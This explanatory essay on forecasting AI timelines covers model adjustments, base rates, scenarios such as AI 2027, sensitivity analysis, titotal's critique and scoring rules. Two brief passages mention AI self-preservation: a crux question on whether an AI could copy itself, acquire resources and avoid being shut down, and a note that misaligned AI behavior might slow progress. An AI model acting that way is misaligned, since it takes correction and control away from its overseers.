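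When the AI Futures Project published its model in 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median for AC in late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. In the model, data in effect improves in step with algorithms, but Lifland thought this might not happen. His experience with the AI 2027 timelines model, in which critics had found errors, was another reason for caution. That model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he had set his own median at 2030, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate.

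An adjustment like this is easier to reuse as a proportion of the wait for a milestone than as a number of years. Lifland lengthened a wait of about five years by a third. The same proportion adds only six months to an 18-month wait.

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead judged the model's probabilities overconfident and cut the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The model's compute data were eight months old, and he had since come to expect more spending on AI, which would bring AC forward. But poor judgment or misaligned behavior in AI systems might hold back coding uplift even as their technical skill improved, and there could be problems nobody had thought of.

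His cut is equivalent to a mixture of the model's forecast and a forecast for the case where the model is badly wrong. Suppose that case has a 20% chance, and that in it AC has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. The combined probability is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% by 2030, and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% by 2035. Writing the adjustment this way lets critics dispute specific assumptions. For example, a critic might accept the 20% chance of serious error but think that AC would still be likely by 2035 in that case.

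Kokotajlo adjusted his result only slightly, moving AC one month earlier because events had been running at about three-quarters of the pace in AI 2027, and narrowing his range because the three methods agreed.

Forecasters may adjust any result back to what they already believed. They can reduce this risk by writing down the reason for each adjustment and its size before they see the model's output.

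### Base rates, panels and markets

A *base rate*, which is how often similar things have happened before, is most useful for events that a model of AI leaves out. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used one to estimate the risk that an economic depression would delay AI. If severe depressions happen once every 200 years, there is about a 10% chance of one in any 20-year period. They guessed that half of these would delay AI past 2043, which makes the risk 5%.

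A base rate for the milestone itself is harder to find, because it depends so much on which past predictions are used for comparison. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, many by executives of the companies building them. They judged all 27 predictions whose dates had passed to be too optimistic. But some AI milestones have already arrived sooner than the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected. A forecaster could use the self-driving predictions to argue for later dates, or the survey to argue for earlier ones.

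Laplace's rule of succession gives a starting point that ignores all such details. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956, so the chance of success in the next four years would be 4/75, or about 5%. This figure is unsuitable as a forecast because it leaves out everything known about compute and capabilities, but it shows how strong the other evidence must be to support a higher estimate. Moving from 5% to 60% requires evidence that is about 27 times as likely if success comes within four years as if it does not.

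Panels can contribute knowledge the forecaster lacks and check one person's enthusiasm, but their forecasts have mostly moved in the same direction as everyone else's. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, forecasting platforms and compute-based models have all shifted toward earlier dates. They think this strengthens the signal, although all three shifted in response to the same run of impressive AI systems. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and a panel's median can hide this disagreement.

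A forecaster needs to check that a panel was asked the same question before moving toward its answer. The superforecasters surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a 13% chance to a rapid-progress scenario by 2030, while Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Part of that gap is real disagreement, but the forecasts also differ in what they cover and when they were made. The rapid-progress scenario also requires AI to surpass people at most physical tasks, and the superforecasters were not told to assume that nobody slows AI down. They also answered months before METR's report on Anthropic.

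Forecasters can also easily count a panel's views twice. Kokotajlo's doubling time for coding uplift already reflects Lifland's and Greenblatt's caution, so if he then averaged his date with theirs, their views would influence the result twice.

Prediction markets give traders a financial reason to be right, but prices for distant events need correcting because staked money cannot earn interest elsewhere. At 4% annual interest, a contract that pays $1 in seven years is worth 76 cents today even if the event is certain. A price of 38 cents would therefore imply a 50% chance, unless the market pays interest on stakes.

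No formula gives the right weights for these sources. An untested model deserves less weight against a good panel than a model with a record of successful predictions. If a forecaster's own model gives 60%, a panel gives 30% on the same question, and the forecaster trusts the model three times as much, the combined figure is about 52%. A panel that has no information the forecaster hasn't already used should move the figure much less.

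### How AI 2027 was put together

Some forecasters also write scenarios, because a distribution does not show how one event leads to another. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, Romeo Dean writes that AI 2027, which he co-wrote, began with a workshop run by Kokotajlo and Lifland. Participants had two hours to write a history of the future in five stages, the last of which had to describe the arrival of superintelligence or explain why it would not arrive by 2074. They each chose their median or most likely year for superintelligence, then asked what the world would look like if it arrived in exactly that year.

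The instructions included a test in which an imaginary critic objects that reality will never turn out this way because the story makes too many assumptions. The writer then asks the critic for a change that would make the story more likely without making it less specific. If the critic can't think of one, the story passes. Even a very unlikely story can pass, as long as every equally detailed alternative is less likely.

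Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that branches from the same events.

Lifland helped write a scenario that he thought was probably too early, because it followed the authors' mode rather than their medians, which were later.

### What the detail is for

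Writing out a full story can reveal contradictions that separate estimates would not. Readers found several weak points in Dean's own scenario. One argued that its trillions of dollars in AI revenue would be more plausible if AI gradually became able to learn on the job, instead of mostly lacking that ability until 2033. Another questioned whether China's larger power supply would matter as much as the scenario suggested. By that reader's estimate, the solar panels and batteries to run a $20,000 chip almost around the clock would cost about $4,100, so either country could afford the power. The estimate leaves out land, installation and permits, but it shows how people could put a number on China's advantage.

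Detail also lets people check parts of a forecast before the date it gives for AGI. The AI Futures Project credits Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario with anticipating models that reason step by step, the use of more computing power to run them, and the export controls and expensive training runs already mentioned. It also concedes that he got many things wrong.

A vivid, detailed scenario feels more likely than a vague one, even though every added event makes the scenario less likely.

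Dean wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* in three days, with far less research than went into AI 2027. He recommends starting with what companies seem to be working on now. *AI 2027* started with agents and coding, and his own story started with turning AI into products and making money from them. He then recommends extending a few broad trends, preferably ones with several years of data. His favorite is AI revenue, followed by training compute. Finally, the writer judges when coding will be fully automated and how long the rest of the takeoff will take.

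He also suggests splitting the story at this point into a fairly fast takeoff and a fairly slow one, set at the 30th and 70th percentiles of the writer's own estimates. Dean thinks a fast takeoff favors the United States, which starts with more compute, and a slow one favors China, which would have time to catch up and build more robots. The branches therefore differ in who leads as well as in their dates, which a single story set at the median speed could not have shown. Dean considers the endings the weakest part of his scenario and admits that he based the rise of robots mostly on intuition. The story is more useful for finding research questions than as evidence about the 2030s.

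### Several scenarios without probabilities

Governments often prefer a set of scenarios to a single central one. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress continues, AI in 2030 can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer. If it accelerates, AI matches people at most or all mental work by then. Some variants, such as a "forgetful AI" that reasons well but remembers poorly, change one ability instead of the overall pace.

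Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities because they thought the evidence could not support them. The nine experts they interviewed mostly expected, with low confidence, something between slower and continued progress, and all nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

Each scenario includes an assumption about METR's time horizon. The table shows the horizon each assumption implies for November 2026, starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025.

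| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4.6 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 8 hours |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 10 hours |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 11 hours |

METR's estimate for that month was 27 hours, more than twice the fastest scenario's figure. METR had changed its tasks in between, and Hobbs and colleagues meant their numbers only as illustrations. Even so, in the same month that the OECD published the scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the level at which progress was supposed to stall. A set of scenarios can look broad because they differ widely by 2030, yet cover only a narrow range in the first year because they all start from the same recent trend.

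The fastest scenario also assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if the reduction were 30%, and in 2034 if it were 3%.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Scenarios in the same group differ in other ways, such as how widely people use AI and how far countries cooperate.

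Scenarios without probabilities are still useful for preparation. Sarma and colleagues compare them to military planning for an invasion of Taiwan, which doesn't require planners to agree first on how likely an invasion is. But a government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each scenario. If it treats four scenarios as equally important, it has in effect given each a probability of 25%.

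### How likely is a whole story?

Suppose a scenario has six steps, each with an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Two things can make the true figure much higher.

| Relationship between the steps | Chance that all six happen |
|---|---|
| Independent | 26% |
| A shared cause makes every step 95% likely or 65% likely, with even odds | 41% |
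| All succeed or fail together | 80% |
| Independent, but a fallback rescues half of the failures | 53% |

In the second row, each step still has an 80% chance when considered alone. But if the first few steps succeed, the favorable case is probably the true one, so the later steps become more likely. The correct numbers to multiply are each step's chance given that the earlier ones succeeded: 80%, 83%, 85%, 88%, 90% and 91%. The steps in AI forecasts share many causes. For example, if scaling keeps working, it improves coding, brings in revenue and attracts investment.

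The last row accounts for alternative routes. A company that runs short of web text, for example, may be able to use synthetic data instead. A fallback that works half the time raises each step's chance of success from 80% to 90%.

A milestone is at least as likely as any one scenario that leads to it, because other scenarios can lead to it too. So although it is easy to show that AI 2027 is improbable as written, doing so provides little evidence about when superhuman AI will arrive.

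### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the best-known low forecast built by multiplication. They entered an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges gave AGI a 10–45% chance of arriving by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that AGI must already be in large-scale use, including in robots, for less than $25 an hour. They estimated the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

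| Step | Estimate in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Largely overtaken for work on a computer |
| AI that learns faster than humans | 40% | Overtaken where a computer can check the answers |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Largely overtaken for work on a computer |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Open |
| Mass production of chips and power | 46% | Growing fast, but far from complete |
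| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Open |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Open |
| No derailment by war | 70% | Open |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Open |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | Open |

The product is 0.4%. The authors had relevant expertise. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in several forecasting competitions, and Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at a pharmaceutical company.

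The standard objection, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the *multiple-stage fallacy*, is that dividing an event into enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. People tend not to raise their estimates for later stages enough to reflect success in earlier ones, they overlook alternative routes, and they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of passing each of six stages, and so about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win.

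When many probabilities are multiplied together, small biases in each one have a large effect on the result. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had raised their estimate for every step by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%, their final probability would have been 2.3%, nearly six times as high.

They anticipated the objection and admitted that any framework with ten multiplied probabilities is almost bound to give low odds. They replied that their steps allowed for alternative routes because none depended on a particular kind of algorithm. Their only firm technical commitment was that AGI would run on ordinary semiconductor chips. They also pointed out that many of their conditional probabilities would have been quite different if they had not assumed success in the earlier steps. For example, they expected a world on its way to AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster,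 but also to face a higher risk of war and regulation, since a rival country might lash out and frightened voters might demand action.

The point about war and regulation is a good one, because success at one step can make a later one harder. But the defense is weaker on timing, since a war or depression prevents the milestone only by delaying it past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected suitable hardware to appear only shortly before that deadline, so almost any interruption would cause the world to miss it. If the technical steps are complete by 2030, a five-year delay from a war would still leave time. Faster technical progress should therefore raise the last five estimates as well as the first three.

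The first three have held up worst. In 2023, the reasons for doubting the algorithms were that AI still struggled with walking, driving and radiology, and that GPT-4 was unreliable. METR's time horizon has since risen from about four minutes to 27 hours, although reliability is still a problem.

The second step concerned how fast an AI could learn. People take 20 to 30 years to learn a skilled profession, mostly through practice, and an AI that learned at the same speed would miss the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed several possible ways to learn faster, including practice in simulations and many copies learning in parallel, but thought success was unlikely. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on many checkable problems to produce models that match skilled people at coding. Hobbs and colleagues caution that these gains seem to carry over to other work less well than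 gains from ordinary training, so the original doubt still applies to jobs where success is hard to check.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their cost estimate on the human brain, calculating that matching the brain's computation with 2023 hardware might cost $1 million an hour. Current models are much cheaper to run. At GPT-5's launch price of $10 per million output tokens (word fragments), $25 buys about 1.9 million words, about 200 times what a person can say aloud in an hour. GPT-5 could not replace most workers, and better models may use more computation. But an AI would have to cost thousands of times more to run than GPT-5 to come near the original estimate.

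Raising the first three estimates to 95%, 80% and 80% (rough guesses for illustration) and leaving the other seven unchanged brings the total to 6%. Even if all three were certain, the total would be only 10%, because the estimates for robots, mass production and the five possible derailments would still lower it.

Most of those obstacles do not apply to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Top-Expert-Dominating AI does not need robots or mass production, it can be expensive, and the project assumes that nothing slows development down. That leaves only the first two steps. Multiplying their probabilities gives a 24% chance by 2043 with the 2023 estimates and 76% with the updated guesses.

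## Finding which assumptions the result depends on

*Sensitivity analysis* identifies the assumptions a forecast depends on most. The forecaster changes an input, repeats the calculation and records how far the result moves. This shows which inputs are worth measuring better and which objections matter.

### One assumption at a time

The AI Futures Project's simple coding-uplift method is small enough to test by hand. It starts in August 2026 with a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1x, and a required uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder (AC):

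wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

These values give 21 months. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the other two.

| Assumption | Value that brings AC forward | Wait | Value that delays AC | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 4x | 13 months | 1.2x | 33 months |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 months | 8 months | 34 months |
| Required uplift | 10x | 16 months | 40x | 26 months |

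The present uplift and the doubling time each move the date by more than a year and a half, while the required uplift moves it by less than a year. The doubling time matters because it multiplies the whole wait. The two uplifts are inside a logarithm, so a twofold error in the amount above 1x moves the date by only one doubling time, or five months. The present uplift still has a large effect because its estimates vary widely. The amount above 1x runs from 0.2 to 3, a factor of 15, while the amount needed for AC runs from 9 to 39, a factor of about four. An assumption's effect on the date therefore depends on how uncertain its value is as well as on its place in the formula.

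The 1.2x is the higher of METR's two results from its experiment with open-source developers. The lower one, 1.04x, would give a wait of 44 months, because it cuts AI's contribution to a fifth, from 0.2 to 0.04. A good measurement of the present uplift would therefore narrow the forecast a great deal. If it placed the uplift between 1.7x and 2.5x, the wait would range only from 18 to 24 months.

Bias in staff surveys distorts the estimate of present uplift more than the doubling time. If employees always overstate AI's contribution threefold, a reported uplift of 4x is really 2x, but the amount above 1x doubles at the same rate in both the reported and true figures. The AI Futures Project points out that the bias would have to grow over time to change the trend.

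The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, an assumption the table leaves out. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait for AC would be 18 months, and if each took 10% more, it would be 25 months. This assumption matters little here because AC is only about four doublings away. It matters far more when the AI Futures Model relies on time horizons, where, according to METR, the parameter for superexponential growth could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

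### Assumptions that matter in combination

Changing one input at a time doesn't show what happens when two are wrong together. The next table keeps the required uplift at 20x and varies the other two inputs.

| Present uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 9 months | 13 months | 21 months |
| 2x | 15 months | 21 months | 34 months |
| 1.2x | 23 months | 33 months | 53 months |

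Lowering the present uplift from 2x to 1.2x adds eight months if uplift doubles every 3.5 months, but 19 months if it doubles every eight months. If the required uplift is also 40x, the wait is 61 months, whereas adding the three separate delays from the first table would give only 51.

In Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast, most of the apparent importance of the curve's shape also depended on his estimate of the doubling time. According to the AI Futures Project, switching to exponential growth delayed his date for AC to 2034, but only to 2030 when he also used the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months.

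METR's simplified timelines model reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. Thomas Kwa, who built it, tested how each one affected the date when AI automates 99% of AI research. Only two had a large effect: how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how much more efficient software must become for automation to spread. Setting the first to 0.9, near the top of its range, gave a median of 2034. The second pushed the median as late as 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation took more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Kwa concluded that a date after 2036 would need high values for both.

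An assumption can be crucial to one question about AI research and almost irrelevant to another. The relative importance of labor and compute hardly affected Kwa's dates, because both grow quickly in his model. But in the calculation that infers labor uplift from METR's assessment of Anthropic, the same kind of parameter can change the answer from 6x to 63x.

A sensitivity analysis also covers only the assumptions the forecaster varies. All of Kwa's simulations use the same fixed path for staff and compute, so they don't measure the effect of a compute slowdown.

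### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind AI 2027 after working through its code. The simpler of the model's two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, then estimated when AI would reach the horizon of a superhuman coder, which Lifland set at ten years. The forecasters gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

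The infinitely many doublings on that curve take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by early 2029, regardless of the starting horizon or the required one. titotal credited a Reddit user with finding that the simulation's most likely date was still in mid-2026 after changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds.

If AI gives no help with research, the curve takes 37 months to go from 15 minutes to ten working years, and 45 months to get there from 15 nanoseconds. Starting 60 billion times lower therefore adds only eight months, whereas it would add 13 years on an exponential curve.

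The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the arithmetic but rejects the test because, if doublings get easier as AI improves, an AI with a much shorter time horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time. Extending the curve backward this way gives a doubling time of about 16 years at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and about 160 years to get from there to a horizon of 15 minutes.

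The reply is right that changing only one of the two inputs gives a meaningless answer. But the date when the forecast reaches infinity still depended entirely on the initial doubling time and the 10% reduction. The forecasters had allowed for uncertainty in the doubling time but treated the 10% as exact.

| Reduction in each successive doubling time | Wait from 15 minutes to ten working years |
|---|---|
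| 0% (exponential) | 73 months |
| 5% | 51 months |
| 10% | 37 months |
| 15% | 28 months |

Lifland let the reduction vary in a revised version that appeared around the time of the critique. For the next model, he estimated how much easier longer doublings should be, without knowing what his answers implied for the curve. His answers implied a reduction of 7% per doubling for the range from hours to weeks and 30% for the range from weeks to years. He chose 8%, partly because 30% fit past data badly. The AI Futures Project said it should have given superexponential growth more than 45% weight, but it based this on conceptual arguments and agreed that the data provided little support.

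titotal also ran the model backward. AI was supposed to be speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 in 2025, but the same formula gave about 0.6 for 2022, as if early chatbots had slowed researchers down. The forecasters themselves believed that AI had helped slightly.

The cause was a bug in how the model filled in the speedup from AI between 1.1x in 2025 and 8.5x for a superhuman coder. Lifland meant the model to multiply the amount above 1x by the same factor at each step, but the code multiplied the whole speedup. Halfway along, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06x instead of the intended 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87x. The model therefore overestimated the speedup between the two endpoints, and fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months.

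After the fix, the superexponential curve fit METR's past measurements much better, while the exponential curve fit the earliest ones worse. The AI Futures Project said the good fit was largely luck, since nobody had run this test before publication. Even a good fit would have been weak evidence, as titotal showed with two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that matched the past data about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

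The curve that most readers saw was a simplified illustration, not an output of the model. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had pointed to new AI results as consistent with that curve. The AI Futures Project apologized and later found a bug in the curve too. It added that the curve had predicted longer horizons for 2025 than the model did, so the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines if they had been compared with the model's actual output.

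The forecasters preferred their other method, which began with the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, and added time for abilities the benchmark doesn't test. titotal objected that the curve fitted to estimate this date required guessing the maximum score, and that the forecasters had entered their own dates into the simulation instead of those from the curve. The AI Futures Project defended its use of judgment, agreed that its explanation had been unclear, and dropped RE-Bench from the next model.

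Another critic, Peter Johnson, found more problems. Fixing these, the ones titotal had found, and a few smaller issues moved the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder, under Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal thought that a model needs either a strong theoretical justification or a tested fit to data before anyone bases life decisions on it, and that this one had neither. People should prefer plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, arguing that it would also be shaky and would encourage overconfidence.

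The AI Futures Project replied that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. Law school, for example, costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone who ignores AI because it is too speculative in effect assumes that AGI is far away, while someone who avoids all long commitments assumes that it may be close. Even people who claim "extreme uncertainty" have to choose a forecast, because giving AGI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next thousand years leads to very different plans from giving some weight to the short timelines common at AI companies. The project argued that combining a model with intuition is better than using intuition alone.

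The critique is good evidence for publishing models, because titotal could find the bug by reading public code. A forecast based only on intuition can't be checked that way. The critique is also a reason not to trust a new model's output until outsiders have tested it. The corrected model came close to the 2030 median that Lifland had set by judgment. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, that will not show the original calculation was sound, because it reached that year partly through errors.

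### A five-year change with little new data

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. With Lifland's median settings, the new model's date for a superhuman coder is December 2031. That is about three years later than the old model's date with exponential growth (September 2028) and about five years later than its date with superexponential growth (January 2027). The AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference as follows.

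| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates for various parameters | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute becomes an input | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. The rest came from changes to the equations and from revised estimates and projections.

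A sensitivity analysis would not have revealed some of the most important errors. In the old model, the forecasters had assumed without realizing it that software improvements never get harder to find. Under that assumption, if AI doubled researchers' output, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. No parameter represented the assumption, so varying the parameters could not have exposed it. Building a second model with different equations is a better way to find such assumptions.

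In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that new data had soon moved the forecasters' dates earlier again. Most of the previous move to later dates reflected what the forecasters had learned about their model, but a reader who saw only the headline dates might have concluded that AI progress had slowed sharply in 2025 and then recovered.

### Finding cruxes between people

Two people who disagree may be using different models, or no explicit model at all. Researchers can still ask them which future events would change their minds.

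*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find which assumptions forecasts of AI risk depend on. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible.

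The institute scores questions by their *value of information*, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change a forecast. A simple version is:

value = chance of yes × change in forecast after yes + chance of no × change in forecast after no

The answer to a question may change two people's forecasts and still leave them just as far apart. In an invented example, Ana gives AC a 60% chance by the end of 2028 and Ben gives it 20%.

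| Question about 2027 | Forecaster | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a controlled study find a coding uplift above 4x? | Ana | 50% | 80% | 40% | 20 points |
| | Ben | 20% | 60% | 10% | 16 points |
| Does the chip supply keep growing on trend? | Ana | 50% | 90% | 30% | 30 points |
| | Ben | 50% | 35% | 5% | 15 points |

The chip question has a higher average value, but it is useless as a crux because its answer isn't expected to bring Ana and Ben closer together. A yes would leave them 55 points apart and a no would leave them 25 apart, which averages to 40, the gap they started with. The uplift study would leave them 20 points apart after a yes and 30 after a no. If a yes has a 35% chance, midway between their estimates, the expected gap is 26.5 points, about a third smaller than the original 40.

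The uplift study works better because Ana and Ben expect different results from it. If two people agree on the chance of each answer, and the same person would have the higher forecast after either one, learning the answer cannot shrink the gap between their forecasts on average. Anthropic's use of experiment compute is a promising crux because Tadepalli suspects it has risen well above its trend, while Cotra's calculation assumes it has not.

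Neither group of real participants moved much toward the other during the study. One of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of 20. A leading question was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the study as an exploration of the method's limits.

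Events before 2030 may contain little information about 2100. The groups' forecasts were also much closer over a thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might happen. Cruxes should be more useful for medium-term forecasts, because events in 2027 are much closer to a milestone expected in 2028.

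*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* says that the adversarial collaboration shows better than similar projects why forecasters disagree, but that readers cannot use its cruxes to improve their own understanding of the world. A reader can learn that the answer to a question would change someone's forecast by one point without learning why.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a more structured way to find questions. Researchers ask experts to name an event that would change their view of the final outcome, then further events that would matter if the first one happens or if it doesn't. The result is a tree of questions with a probability on each branch.

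For example, a forecaster might give AC a 55% chance by the end of 2028, rising to 80% if coding uplift passes 4x by mid-2027 and falling to 30% if it doesn't. If uplift falls short, the forecaster might then ask whether a temporary chip shortage was responsible, and raise the forecast from 30% to 45% if it was or lower it to 20% if it wasn't. If uplift passes 4x, the forecaster may not need to ask about chips.

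To score the questions, eight forecasters, most of them superforecasters, estimated how each answer would change the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. On average, the tree questions that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The popular questions are a weak baseline, because nobody chose them for what they might reveal about extinction. The scores also depend on eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and they might react differently when they learn the answers.

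### Four tests for any forecast

A reader can start checking a published forecast, without rebuilding the whole model, by seeing how well it fits the past. The uplift calculation, run backward from 2x in August 2026, gives 1.2x for September 2025 and 1.6x for April 2026. Anthropic's survey of heavy users found a similar 1.25x in September, but its April survey found 4x, far above the calculated figure. Redwood Research's guess for overall productivity in April was closer, at 1.55x. Kokotajlo already knew most of these figures when he chose his inputs, so the close matches are weak support for the forecast. Kwa doubts that he could test his own model on data from before 2026, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

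The next test is to insert critics' values. Tadepalli's 1.3x would make the wait 30 months and put AC in early 2029, while Cotra's 10x would shorten it to five months, in early 2027. Both figures concern research labor as a whole, so they are only rough substitutes for coding uplift. Someone who has to be ready by 2030 would make the same decision with either figure. But if uplift also doubles only every eight months, Tadepalli's figure puts AC in August 2030, and the choice of figure then matters to that decision.

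Removing a component from a model shows how much the forecast depends on it. When Lifland ran his preferred version of the AI 2027 timelines model without any speedup from AI research assistance, the median moved about four years later, while the most likely date hardly changed. Anyone who doubted the speedup had good reason to reject his median. By contrast, Kwa's model gives a 2032 median without relying on superhuman research taste or full automation.

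The last step is to identify what observation would refute the forecast. Redwood Research criticized Anthropic for predicting powerful AI by early 2027 without also predicting what would happen before then. Kokotajlo was more specific in December 2025, saying that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less would be evidence for later ones.

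The uplift calculation similarly implies that coding uplift should reach 5x in June 2027. If a careful study found 3x instead, and the August 2026 figure of 2x was right, the doubling time would be ten months. AC would then arrive in early 2030, almost two years later than originally forecast.

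## Scoring the forecast and revising it

A single observation, such as the coding uplift in June 2027, can show that a forecast is off course, but judging a forecaster takes many observations and a scoring rule chosen before the results are in. Forecasters of AI progress now have a record to judge, because many of the questions they answered between 2022 and 2025 now have known answers.

### Scoring probabilities

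One result rarely proves a probability wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, that may be bad judgment or bad luck. Evaluators therefore score each forecast and average the scores. The most common scoring rule is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

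The Brier score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The expected penalty is lowest when *p* = *q*. Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70%, but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

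Another proper rule, the *logarithmic score*, is −log₂ of the probability given to whatever happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. This matters for AI because forecasters have often given very low probabilities to things that then happened. In a 2022 tournament, for example, participants gave a low probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so.

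| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| Always answers 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Both groups did badly, and their Brier scores are almost the same. Their logarithmic scores differ more clearly, because the experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the other group did.

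Neither rule helps much with a milestone that is still years away. Suppose one forecaster gives the Automated Coder (AC) a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, another gives it 2%, and it doesn't arrive. The second forecaster gets the better score, but the first had given this result a 90% chance and the second 98%, so it should shift anyone's odds between the two by a factor of only 1.09.

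### Scoring a scenario by its pace

A scenario makes many predictions about the years before the milestone, so people can test it sooner. The AI Futures Project scores *AI 2027* with a *pace* multiplier. A pace of 1x means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5x means that they are moving half as fast. For a quantity that rises over time, a simple version is:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time it really took

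When AI 2027 was published in April 2025, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. The leading company in the scenario was worth $500 billion by June, two months later, but OpenAI took six months, until October, to reach that valuation. By this measure, progress was about a third as fast as in the scenario.

The pace then gives new dates for the rest of the scenario. AI 2027 puts full coding automation at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence by the end of that year.

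| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

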